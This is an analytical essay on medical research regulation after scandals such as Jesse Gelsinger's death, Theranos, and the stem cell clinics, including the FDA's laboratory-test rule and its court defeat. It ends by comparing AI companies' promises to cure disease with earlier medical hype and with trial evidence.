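Jesse Gelsinger's father and Adil Shamoo, who led a group that campaigned for research volunteers, wrote in *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (Gelsinger and Shamoo, 2008) that "no progress has been made" in repairing the system. They wanted a national law that would cover all research on people. Their evidence varies in strength.

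Federal rules covered only studies that used federal money or tested a product that was part of an application to the FDA. By one estimate, 30 per cent of studies fell outside them. The gap mattered less in gene therapy, because FDA regulations applied to all trials in that field, including the one in which Jesse Gelsinger died.

The extra scrutiny of gene therapy in early 2000 does not seem to have led to a lasting rise in inspections overall. In 2007 the department's inspector general estimated that the FDA, with 200 inspectors, had inspected about 1 per cent of 350,000 trial sites, or about 3,500, in the fiscal years 2000 to 2005. In May 2000 Raub had told the Senate that the FDA reviewed about 600 investigators a year, which would be 3,600 over six years.

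They cite only eight deaths and 386 adverse events reported to federal officials between 1990 and 2000, when one would expect hundreds of deaths and tens of thousands of adverse events. These figures do not show whether the reforms worked, because nearly all of that period came before the new rules.

They also concede some progress. Ethics boards would no longer readily approve a study that took people with schizophrenia off their medication until they relapsed, and gene therapy now had a working system for reporting harm. An FDA official had told Paul Gelsinger that Jesse would still be alive if that system had existed earlier, but this is doubtful. Severe reactions among the earlier volunteers were the clearest warning in the trial, but the FDA's Jay Siegel had explained to the RAC that "severe" and "serious" mean different things. A very abnormal liver test is severe, but it may not count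 as serious if the patient does not need to be in hospital. Prompt reporting rules cover serious events, so they might not have applied to the earlier volunteers' liver results either before or after the reform. The team's own stopping rule, which it had agreed to before the first infusion, would have caught the danger. Pooled reports from other adenovirus trials might have alarmed somebody, but the FDA already had most of those.

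Whether volunteers became safer after 2000 cannot be proved or disproved, because widespread under-reporting makes the earlier injury rates unknowable. There was some progress, since investigators had new duties and at least some of them complied. Enforcement was the weakest part. Obasogie (2009) argued in *Ten Years Later* that protections seemed to be waning, and he too criticized practice more than the text of the rules. The FDA's confidentiality has also continued after the reforms, as its silence about the third death of a Sarepta patient in July 2025 showed.

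### Research ethics in South Korea after Hwang

When Hwang's fraud was exposed, South Korea already had a bioethics law that covered his buying of eggs, but it had no comparable rules against fabricating data.

The government filled that gap mainly through institutions. According to *Between Fraud and Hope*, it required universities and research institutes to create or strengthen ethics boards, which review studies on people, and committees to investigate suspected misconduct. *Ethical Modernization* (Kim and Park, 2013) describes how officials studied American and European systems and combined elements of both. It argues that Korean reformers were responding to anger at home and trying to meet international standards. The second motive may help explain why the reforms went beyond stem cells, because a country that wanted to lead in science needed foreign journals and collaborators to believe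 its results.

A required committee may still fail to act against a star scientist. Duke's leaders let a suspect's senior colleague help answer the complaint, and a Korean university with a famous scientist could be tempted to do the same. Seoul National University's panel did its job well, but it worked under national scrutiny.

The new committees also did little to address a problem that grew as the field recovered. *Between Fraud and Hope* calls the ethical and safety concerns about the rapid commercialisation of stem cells a serious new challenge. Misconduct committees can find out whether a scientist invented a result, but they are not designed to judge whether a treatment that a company sells to patients is safe or works.

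### Duke and the Institute of Medicine's recommendations

After Duke closed its cancer trials, the Institute of Medicine, a private body that advises the government, recommended how researchers should develop tests based on large sets of genetic or similar data. Its 2012 report called for a "bright line" between discovering a test and using it on patients. Before that second stage, researchers should finalize every step of the test, including the computer code, and confirm that it works on samples not used to design it. They should make the data and code available to others. A laboratory certified under CLIA should run the test, and the researchers should consult the FDA before using it to choose anyone's treatment.

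These steps closely match the faults that Bradford Perez and the university's outside reviewers had found at Duke. Baggerly and Coombes spent years reconstructing analyses that they could have checked quickly if the researchers had been required to publish their code.

The institute could not make anyone follow its advice. The National Cancer Institute, which had asked for the report, did the most to apply it. In October 2013 its statistician Lisa McShane and her colleagues published a checklist of 30 criteria for deciding whether such a test was ready to guide patients' treatment in a trial. The agency said it would use the checklist to judge proposals for trials it sponsored, so the advice became close to a condition of funding in the area where Duke had gone wrong. Other funders and journals could choose whether to use it.

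Among other things, the institute advised universities to manage conflicts of interest and involve statisticians properly, but this again relied on the willingness of people like those who had protected Potti's laboratory. The institute also asked the FDA to decide how it would oversee laboratory-developed tests. The agency did not issue a final rule until 2024, and that rule lasted less than a year. So the recommendations were adopted where a funder could enforce them.

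### What the successful reforms had in common

Reform seems to come more easily when the public can identify a victim, when somebody has proved concealment, and when an agency already has the legal power to act. These are hypotheses from a handful of famous cases, and scandals that led to no reform are easier to forget.

The best evidence is for legal power, because the Gelsinger case allows a comparison of reforms proposed after the same death and the same concealment. The FDA demanded monitoring plans within six months of the death, and the NIH could attach training and reporting duties to its grants. Only Congress could authorize fines and extend protections to all human research. By 2008, according to Gelsinger and Shamoo, the bills they supported were stuck in committee without a hearing, and the reforms they listed did not include the fines.

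Concealment probably also affects which rules follow a failure. The French leukaemias had young victims, and regulators had ample power to stop trials. The doctors reported the cancers openly, and the FDA put trials on hold but did not overhaul research ethics. At Duke, the Institute of Medicine published its report three years before the official finding of misconduct in 2015, when the government had not yet established that anyone had lied.

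An identifiable victim may speed reform without being essential to it. Gelsinger's name and his father's testimony drew the Senate's attention to reporting failures that had gone on for years. Hwang's egg donors remained largely anonymous, but South Korea reformed anyway because the public felt deceived.

Having a proposal ready may be just as important. The NIH had already drafted its rule on RAC review, and federal inspectors had been warning for two years that ethics boards were overworked. Officials with a plan could act while the public was paying attention, though they sometimes took longer than they would have without a scandal.

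Theranos only partly fits this pattern. Its customers could testify in court, prosecutors proved deceit, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had the power to close its laboratory. But existing law was enough, so CMS acted without writing a new rule.

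## Rules that were narrowed, struck down or bypassed

CLIA let CMS close the Theranos laboratory, but it regulates how laboratories work, not whether the tests they design are sound. A court struck down the FDA's attempt to fill that gap. By then the NIH had ended its public reviews of gene therapy trials, and some states had begun to let doctors sell stem cell treatments that the FDA had not approved.

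### Half a century without enforcement

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in 1976, and the agency maintains that these powers always covered diagnostic tests, whoever made them. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) explains why the agency chose not to regulate most laboratory-developed tests. Hospital laboratories made them by hand, in small numbers, for local patients, and the doctors who interpreted the results worked in the same institution. By the 2020s, companies were marketing tests nationwide and running them in large volumes with complex software, and doctors were using them to screen for common diseases and choose cancer treatments.

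CLIA, which Congress passed in 1988, requires a laboratory to have a certificate, a qualified director, outside checks of its proficiency and regular inspections, according to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. These requirements cover whether the laboratory measures a substance accurately (analytical validity), but not whether the measurement identifies or predicts a disease (clinical validity). A laboratory could measure a protein accurately and sell the result as a cancer test even if the protein had nothing to do with cancer.

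The FDA tried several times to change its policy on tests that laboratories develop themselves. In 1992 it suggested that it might have authority over these tests. The laboratories objected at once, and the agency assured them that it did not intend to use that authority routinely. In 2010 it said it was reconsidering its policy. A 2012 law then required it to notify Congress before publishing any plan to regulate the tests, according to Public Citizen's *Secrets of the Youngest Female Health Care Ex-Billionaire*. The agency published a draft plan in 2014. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee told it to suspend that work, and in January 2017 the agency left the matter to Congress.

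Congress could not agree either. A 2007 bill would have declared every laboratory-developed test a device, while a 2011 bill would have had CMS review most of them. The same split reappeared in 2020 between the VALID Act, which would have created a new category of tests under the FDA, and the VITAL Act, which would have left laboratories' tests under CLIA. Dark Daily reported that the VALID Act's supporters got it into a larger Senate bill in 2022, but neither act has passed.

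### The rule of May 2024

On 6 May 2024 the FDA published a final rule that added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. The agency planned to start enforcing its existing device requirements in stages.

| From | What laboratories would have had to do |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Report harm and malfunctions to the FDA, and keep files on complaints |
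| May 2026 | Register, list their tests and follow the rules on labelling and research |
| May 2027 | Follow the FDA's quality rules, including those on how a test is designed |
| November 2027 | Submit high-risk tests to the FDA for review |
| May 2028 | Submit other tests that need review |

The FDA made concessions after receiving more than 6,500 comments on its proposal. It said it would generally not require its own review of tests already on the market, tests that New York State had approved, or tests that a hospital system made for its own patients when nothing else met their need. Most tests that patients relied on in 2024 could therefore have stayed in use. But these concessions were enforcement policy, which the FDA could change, and laboratories had just watched it abandon one such policy.

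### The FDA's evidence

The strongest evidence came from New York, which reviews many laboratory-developed tests before patients can have them. The state reported that faults such as flawed designs and inadequate data kept it from approving more than half of laboratories' original applications. The FDA also cited a direct comparison between laboratories' own tests and an equivalent test it had authorised. Only seven of 19 laboratories correctly reported all the genetic variants in the samples. Critics who reanalysed the data put the figure at eight.

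Central reporting can reveal a fault that a single laboratory might not recognize from one odd result. After several manufacturers reported wrong test results to the FDA, the agency traced them to high levels of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, in patients' blood and got the manufacturers to redesign the affected tests. It could not look for the same fault in laboratories' own tests because it had no list of them.

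The evidence did not show how common bad tests were. Critics called much of it anecdotal, and the FDA replied that the law did not require it to commission its own studies. The agency listed 52 tests that had raised concerns since 2008, 23 of them since 2020, but the rise could reflect closer attention as well as worse tests. The FDA admitted that it did not know exactly how many laboratory-developed tests existed, so nobody could calculate a failure rate, and laboratories had no duty to supply the information needed for one.

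### The laboratories' case

The laboratories argued that CLIA already regulated them and that a test they perform is a medical service, not a product. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), whose members include the testing companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued on 29 May 2024, 23 days after the FDA published the rule. ACLA's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) argued that the rule exceeded the FDA's authority and was "arbitrary and capricious". The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, brought a similar case that August.

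Cost was the laboratories' main practical objection. The FDA estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered 79,114 tests and would introduce about 10,000 more each year. Compliance would cost them more than $1 billion a year, or over $800,000 each on average. The agency conceded that prices might rise and that laboratories might have less to spend on new tests. Small laboratories might have stopped developing tests for rare diseases because they would never recover the cost. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, predicted a "chilling effect on innovation".

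The FDA weighed this against the harm that better tests would prevent. Its central estimates were $3.51 billion a year in benefits and $1.29 billion in costs. But its estimates ranged from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion for benefits and from $566 million to $3.56 billion for costs, so even by the agency's own figures, the rule's costs could have exceeded its benefits.

Laboratories also pointed to their innovations, such as the tests they had developed for BRCA mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Such tests later became standard care. The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) says outside proficiency checks have shown excellent performance in its field for a decade or more. The FDA did not accept such checks as proof that a test was valid.

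### How far Theranos figured in the argument

Both sides of the debate over regulating laboratory-developed tests cited Theranos. The consumer group CSPI (2022), arguing for the VALID Act, said the company had exploited a "loophole" for these tests and cited a customer whose results led her to believe, wrongly, that she had HIV. Opponents of the FDA's rule replied that the agency had cleared one of Theranos's tests and that CMS had dealt with the fraud under CLIA.

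The FDA called this account incomplete. It said it had cleared the test on the data the company supplied, then found serious problems in Theranos's later applications and refused them. Its investigators visited the company's sites less than two months after the clearance, stopped it from distributing an unapproved blood-collection device, and alerted CMS. Erika Cheung, the former employee, had also warned CMS. Still, the refusals suggest that compulsory review would have kept most of Theranos's tests off the market, even though a dishonest company could get one test cleared.

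The scandal influenced policy less than its fame suggests. The FDA issued its draft plan a year before the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the company. The House committee told the agency to suspend work on the plan in 2016, the year CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate, even though public alarm about blood tests was then at its height. When the FDA finally explained why the rule was needed, it relied mainly on New York's figures, its own reviews and changes in the industry.

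### The Texas ruling

On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal court in eastern Texas, struck down the rule, five weeks before its first deadline. He concluded that the legal definition of a device, which lists things such as an "instrument", "machine" and "implant", covers only physical objects. In his view, a laboratory-developed test is a service that professionals perform. When a radiologist reads an X-ray, he wrote, the X-ray machine is a device but the reading is not.

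The FDA had argued that the chemicals and instruments a laboratory combines to produce a result together form a device, as they do in a kit that a company sells. Jordan thought this reasoning would turn nearly every medical procedure into the manufacture of a device. He also found that CLIA would have made little sense if the FDA had already held the same power in 1988. If the FDA were right, he added, laboratories had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years and were protected only because the agency chose not to prosecute them.

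The government had told the court that the two laws complement each other, because CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs a test and device law covers whether the test is well designed. The law firm Ropes & Gray criticised Jordan for not engaging meaningfully with this distinction. Jordan found that the FDA lacked the power to make the rule, so he did not need to decide whether it was reasonable, and his ruling does not change the evidence about inaccurate tests.

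In June 2024, weeks after the FDA issued the rule, the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a doctrine under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under the old doctrine, though the FDA had said when it issued the rule that the law was clear enough for it to win without *Chevron*.

The Trump administration did not appeal, and the FDA withdrew the rule on 19 September 2025. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA LDT rule rescinded* called the withdrawal "largely a formality". The decision not to appeal mattered much more, because it left one district judge's reading of the law in place without review by a higher court.

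### Where laboratory tests stand in late 2026

The FDA can still regulate test kits, the components that laboratories buy and some of the software that interprets results. No federal agency checks the clinical validity of most laboratory-developed tests. New York still runs its own reviews, but Ropes & Gray doubts that most states could afford to do the same.

The VALID Act's approach has lost ground. On 19 May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a bill declaring that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and leaving them to CMS under a stronger version of CLIA. CMS would have to publish a database of how the tests perform, according to ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) says the exclusion from FDA control would apply at once and the new requirements would start two years later.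 Arnold & Porter, in *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), does not regard the bill as deregulation, because it would expand some requirements on validity and transparency. The firm warned in July that little time remained to act before the November elections.

CMS could also strengthen its own regulations, which have changed little since 1992. On 16 July 2026 it asked the public how laboratories should establish that their own tests perform properly, according to National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026). The request did not change the rules, and in 2025 the government had dissolved the expert committee that advised on CLIA. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, the physician Sundling (2026) expected CMS to propose looser rules next. She reminded readers of Theranos and urged them to send comments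 before the 14 September deadline.

### The end of routine RAC review

The NIH's public review of gene therapy trials ended without a lawsuit. The NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC, the committee that conducted the reviews, was still needed. In December 2013, Check Hayden reported, the institute advised the NIH to end the committee's individual reviews of most trials. The FDA, hospital ethics boards and local biosafety committees already examined these trials, and an additional review took time. Other experimental treatments, some just as dangerous, did not have to go through a public committee. The institute wanted to keep the RAC for exceptional cases, such as a vector never before given to a person.

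The NIH adopted this approach in 2016. In August 2018 its director, Francis Collins, and the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, proposed to end the reviews altogether. They argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the risks of gene therapy were no longer unusual or unpredictable enough to need special oversight. The change took effect in April 2019. Investigators no longer had to register trials with the NIH or report harm to it, which ended most of what the agency had added after Gelsinger's death. The FDA's requirements remained. A new committee, NExTRAC, replaced the RAC. It advises the NIH on emerging biotechnology but does not review individual trials.

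Collins and Gottlieb had a good case, because by 2018 doctors had given gene therapy to thousands of patients, the FDA had licensed some of the treatments, and the RAC had lost its power to veto trials two decades earlier. Yet some of the risks were still poorly understood. Earlier that year James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, reported that high doses of an AAV vector had caused severe liver and nerve damage in animals. In 2020 and 2021 four boys died after receiving high doses of AAV in a trial for a rare muscle disease.

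The RAC might not have prevented those deaths, since the FDA had approved the trial and could see the safety data. But the RAC met in public. At one of its meetings, Gelsinger's family heard what had gone wrong, and relatives of patients who have died in recent trials have no similar meeting to attend.

### Clinics that sell stem cells

Stem cell clinics went ahead without any change in the rules. Scientists had raised hopes about embryonic stem cells, and the clinics used those hopes to sell other cells, usually from the patient's own fat or bone marrow. These are much less versatile, but the clinics could advertise "stem cells" for arthritis or Parkinson's disease without explaining the difference. In 2016 the bioethicist Leigh Turner and the biologist Paul Knoepfler counted 570 such clinics in the United States. By 2021 Turner had found more than 2,700.

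Some clinics also made their treatments look like research by listing them on the government's register of clinical trials. In 2015 a Florida clinic injected three elderly women in both eyes with cells from their own fat, and all three suffered severe loss of sight. Doctors described the cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017. Each woman had paid $5,000, which should have been a warning sign, because genuine trials rarely charge participants.

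Under FDA rules, doctors can transplant a patient's own tissue without a licence if they barely alter it and it does its usual job. Otherwise the tissue counts as a drug, and the seller needs FDA approval. Clinics argued that they were practising medicine with the patient's own tissue. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2014, in a case about a Colorado company that grew patients' marrow cells in a laboratory. The FDA sued the Florida clinic and a Californian chain in 2018. It won an injunction in Florida, which an appeals court upheld in 2021. In California the trial judge ruled for the clinics in 2022, but another appeals court reversed the decision in September 2024.

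The laboratories won in Texas by arguing that they were offering a professional service, much the same argument that had failed for the clinics. The outcomes differed mainly because of the law. A doctor who injects cells puts a physical substance into a patient to treat a disease, which fits the legal definition of a drug, whereas a laboratory sends the doctor a result.

After losing in the appeals courts, supporters of the treatments had more success in state legislatures. Texas allowed them in 2017 for patients with severe chronic or terminal illness, and Utah allowed treatments with cells from the placenta in 2024. Since July 2025 Florida has let doctors use unapproved stem cell treatments for orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain. The doctors must get the cells from facilities that meet certain standards, tell patients that the FDA has not approved the treatment, and get written consent.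 Montana went further in 2025 by creating licences for centres that offer experimental treatments in general.

These laws do not cancel federal law, so a doctor who complies with Florida's may still be selling an unlicensed drug. The state laws still matter because the FDA has rarely taken clinics to court. In 2017 it gave them three years to comply with federal rules, and it later extended the deadline to May 2021. If the agency leaves doctors in these states alone, it will tolerate a growing industry that it believes it has the power to regulate, as it did with laboratories. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said in 2025 that he wanted patients to have easier access to stem cells.

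### Why protections weaken

Fading public attention could explain only some of these cases. The NIH dropped its reviews almost 20 years after Gelsinger died, when few people would have noticed, but the FDA's plan for laboratory tests stalled while Theranos was in the headlines.

Organised interests explain more of what happened to the laboratory rule. A few large companies and professional societies expected to bear much of its cost, and they had opposed similar plans since 1992. ACLA could also afford eminent lawyers, including Paul Clement and Laurence Tribe, to argue that the FDA lacked authority. The patients who would have benefited are scattered, and most people with a wrong test result never find out. Some of the opposition was about more than money. Diana DeGette, a Democrat, and Larry Bucshon, a Republican, had sponsored the VALID Act, but they called the FDA's version "a burdensome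 rule based on an inflexible statute".

Old promises of cures can weaken the rules meant to protect patients, because patients who believe them sometimes press for fewer protections. Those who want stem cells may have tried everything else, and supporters of Florida's law argued that people were already travelling abroad for treatment. A warning that a treatment is unproven may not deter someone who has heard for 20 years that stem cells will one day cure their disease.

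The contrast between laboratories and clinics suggests that a clear statute is the best protection against a lawsuit, but a statute doesn't help if the agency decides not to enforce it or Congress changes it. The FDA needed its rule because Congress had failed to pass a new law, and the rule was weak because the agency had to base it on a law from 1976 instead.

Experience can also justify loosening a rule. This argument is persuasive for most of the RAC's work, because doctors had learned a great deal about gene therapy and other bodies still reviewed each trial. It does not fit laboratory tests, where the FDA argued that the risks had grown since 1976 and the judge did not rule on that question. It is weakest for the stem cell clinics, because state legislators allowed their treatments without waiting for trials to show that they worked.

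## AI developers' benefit claims set beside the medical ones

Several heads of AI companies have promised to end the diseases that gene therapists and stem cell researchers once hoped to cure. The latest promise came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, began marketing its shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

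### The claims and their deadlines

The forecast was more cautious when it first appeared, in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, starting only once "powerful AI" existed. By this he meant a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies and able to work alone for weeks. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026, but wrote that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

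Other executives have made looser claims. In September 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, about the output of ten nuclear reactors, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer. The Independent's *ChatGPT boss predicts when AI could cure cancer* noted that he had just announced an enormous programme to build computing capacity. Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation, listed "faster medical breakthroughs" among AI's potential benefits in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

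Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a related company that designs drugs with AI. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that he believes drug discovery could become "1,000 times more efficient". Song's *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* recounts, with some disbelief, that he spoke of "one day solving all disease" at Google's developer conference in May.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Measure | Outside judge |
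|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | Decades of progress in biology in five to ten years | Starts when "powerful AI" arrives | Loose: the pace of major discoveries | None |
| Hassabis, 2025 | Isomorphic's drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025, later moved to the end of 2026 | The start of a trial | Regulators and trial registers |
| Altman, September 2025 | AI might work out how to cure cancer | None, only an amount of computing power | None | None |
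| Hassabis, February 2026 | Drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient | None | A number with no starting point | None |
| Taylor, March 2026 | Faster medical breakthroughs | None | None | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four kinds of disease become relics | Before November 2036 | Partial: nobody has said how rare a "relic" is | None named, though health statistics are public |

Only the promise to start trials has a firm deadline, a clear measure and an outside judge, and Isomorphic missed its deadline. In July 2025 its president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune (2025) that trials were finally close. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported in January that Hassabis now expected them by the end of 2026. Despite the delay, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced in May that it had raised $2.1 billion, some of it from a British government fund.

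Amodei's 2026 statements are harder to reconcile with one another. On 15 August he posted a message about distrust of AI, part of which Willison (2026) reproduced. He called the promise that AI will cure cancer a cliché and said that "most people think it is deceptive". He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. According to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, he vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. On 23 September, after Claude had found a molecular machine that may offer a new way of editing genes, he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. The investor video came out 12 weeks after the August message.

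He may have thought the new discovery justified the change. In the video, he dropped the essay's conditions from his forecast and kept only "I think", though he went on to say that "an age of miracles" was possible "if we do this right". Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, writing that AI was "potentially" curing these diseases. Such qualifiers let a speaker describe a cure without quite promising one, as they did in the British stem cell debate of 2000.

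The decline of infectious disease is a rough guide to how long it takes to nearly eliminate a major cause of death. Infectious disease caused about a third of American deaths in 1900, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), and it took several decades, with clean water, vaccines and antibiotics, to make most of those deaths rare.

### Earlier promises about AI

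People were comparing AI with genetic engineering more than 40 years ago. Dickson (1984) observed in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Genetic Engineering* that few obscure academic subjects had become commercial as quickly as AI, and looked to the new biotechnology industry for lessons. AI companies were then selling "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. John Fox of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund made the same comparison in *Knowledgeable Machines*, his review of a book about these programs, where he wrote that knowledge engineering was "all the rage, just as genetic engineering was a few years ago".

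The two industries also overlapped. *The business machine in biology* (Stevens, 2022) traces how companies commercialised AI in the life sciences. One of the first, IntelliGenetics, grew out of work at Stanford University on software for molecular biologists.

The two fields then did very differently. Genetic engineers already had a product on the market, human insulin made by bacteria, which the FDA had approved in 1982. Much of the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and AI companies spent years avoiding the term "artificial intelligence", as Samulski later avoided "gene therapy". An investor could not have told from the excitement around both fields in 1984 which one was about to fail.

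IBM's Watson for Oncology is a closer precedent for today's claims. In February 2011 the Watson computer beat two champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon announced that it would apply the technology to medicine. Its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, called health care IBM's moonshot. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, and IBM sold it to hospitals around the world. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into three groups: recommended, worth considering and to be avoided.

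In September 2017 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of STAT reported that IBM had published no scientific paper showing how the system affected doctors or patients. The recommendations came from the New York doctors' own preferences, although IBM had suggested in its marketing that the computer drew them from a mass of medical data. In July 2018 the same reporters obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one example, a hypothetical lung cancer patient was already bleeding, and the system suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Nobody showed that the system had harmed a real patient. The University of Texas's MD Anderson Cancer Center had by then spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it.

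IBM and its customers mostly measured concordance, meaning how often Watson agreed with a hospital's own doctors. At a hospital group in India it agreed in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. At a South Korean hospital its first choice matched the doctors' in 49 per cent of 656 colon cancer cases. Neither figure shows whether patients would have lived longer on Watson's advice. Because concordance counts the doctors' choice as correct, a program would lose points whenever it improved on that choice, and could score 100 per cent without being of any use to the doctors.

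In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and software of its Watson Health division to an investment firm. The division's failure did not stop hospitals from using medical AI. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 authorised medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. These devices do narrower jobs than Watson was supposed to do, and their makers needed FDA authorisation before selling them.

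### What AI has delivered to medicine so far

A Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 avoided the problem with concordance by scoring answers against the correct diagnosis. Microsoft describes the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

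This is a large gain on a task that matters to patients. However, every case from the journal involves a disease, so the cases cannot show how often the system would diagnose one in a healthy person. Such false alarms would have been the main danger if Theranos had persuaded healthy people to test themselves often.

AI is also making the first steps of drug design easier. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, work that usually needs specialised software. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11 per cent of the designs bound. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Researchers who can expect that success rate will save a lot of laboratory time. But a protein that binds to its target is not yet a treatment.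 Cystic fibrosis researchers were at a similar point in the early 1990s, when they could get a gene into lung cells but did not know whether it would help anyone.

For *AI in Science*, published in September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

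Some drugs designed with AI have been tried in patients. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine reported results in *Nature Medicine* from 71 people in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose of its drug, rentosertib, had gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo had lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug helps people live longer.

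Dubach (2026) reported that the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by February 2026. He found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-designed drugs succeed in Phase I, the first small trials, which mainly test safety, against 40 to 65 per cent of drugs historically. In Phase II, where doctors first look for evidence that a drug works, about 40 per cent of each kind succeed. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, puts the average success rate in Phase III, the large final trials, at 57.8 per cent. If AI-designed drugs match that rate, 100 drugs of each kind would fare as follows.

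| Of 100 drugs entering trials | Conventional | AI-designed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed in Phase I | 40–65 | 80–90 |
| Also succeed in Phase II | 16–26 | 32–36 |
| Also succeed in Phase III | 9–15 | 18–21 |

On these assumptions, AI would raise the yield of successful drugs by a fifth at the low end and to a little over double at the high end. The improvement so far is in safety and how the body handles the drug. The equal Phase II rates suggest that designers are still not much better at predicting which biological targets will affect a disease.

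Drug companies seem to have accounted for this in their deals. Dubach reports that Isomorphic's agreements with them are nominally worth more than $4 billion, but that only $82.5 million was paid in cash up front. The rest depends on results, so the contracts include the measures that the public claims lack. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told Fortune (2026) in January that it was "humbling when rubber meets the road".

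### Why a better drug can still need a long trial

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei guessed that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo objects that he conflated a trial's chance of success with its duration. Even when doctors are confident in a drug, they have to recruit patients at many hospitals, ship the drug, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course. Teslo co-founded a project to make trials quicker and cheaper, so she is not defending the present system.

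Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Researchers have a rat model so good that an unusually high 83.7 per cent of Phase III trials succeed, yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are uncommon even among people at high risk, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants, takes three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Companies have mostly stopped developing these drugs because the trials cost too much.

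A much stronger drug could shorten the wait, though. If half the participants in a trial get the new drug and half get the old one, the trial needs about 42 ÷ (ln *r*)² fractures to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, where *r* is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people join on the same day and 1 per cent of those on the old drug break a bone each year. If the new drug cuts fractures by 30 per cent, *r* is 0.7 and the trial needs about 330 fractures, which takes almost four years at about 85 a year. If the drug halves fractures, *r* is 0.5 and the trial needs only 88, so it could finish in about 14 months.

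Amodei's one-year trial is therefore conceivable, but AI would have to find a drug far better than anything on the market, because greater certainty about a moderately good drug would not shorten its trial. Doctors would still have to watch for harms that are slow to appear. If the doctors in the French SCID-X1 trial had stopped watching after a year, they would have missed the leukaemias and reported the treatment as a success.

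Regulators can shorten trials by accepting a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about. Teslo wants more surrogates and thinks AI can help find them, but she notes that getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis took 12 years, largely because companies held the trial data separately and had little reason to pool them. Companies respond strongly to the time saved, and she cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, where the FDA accepts surrogates in about 92 per cent of approvals, attracted 112 per cent more private research money than solid tumours, where it does so in about half. But a surrogate can mislead, as the later trial of Elevidys suggested.

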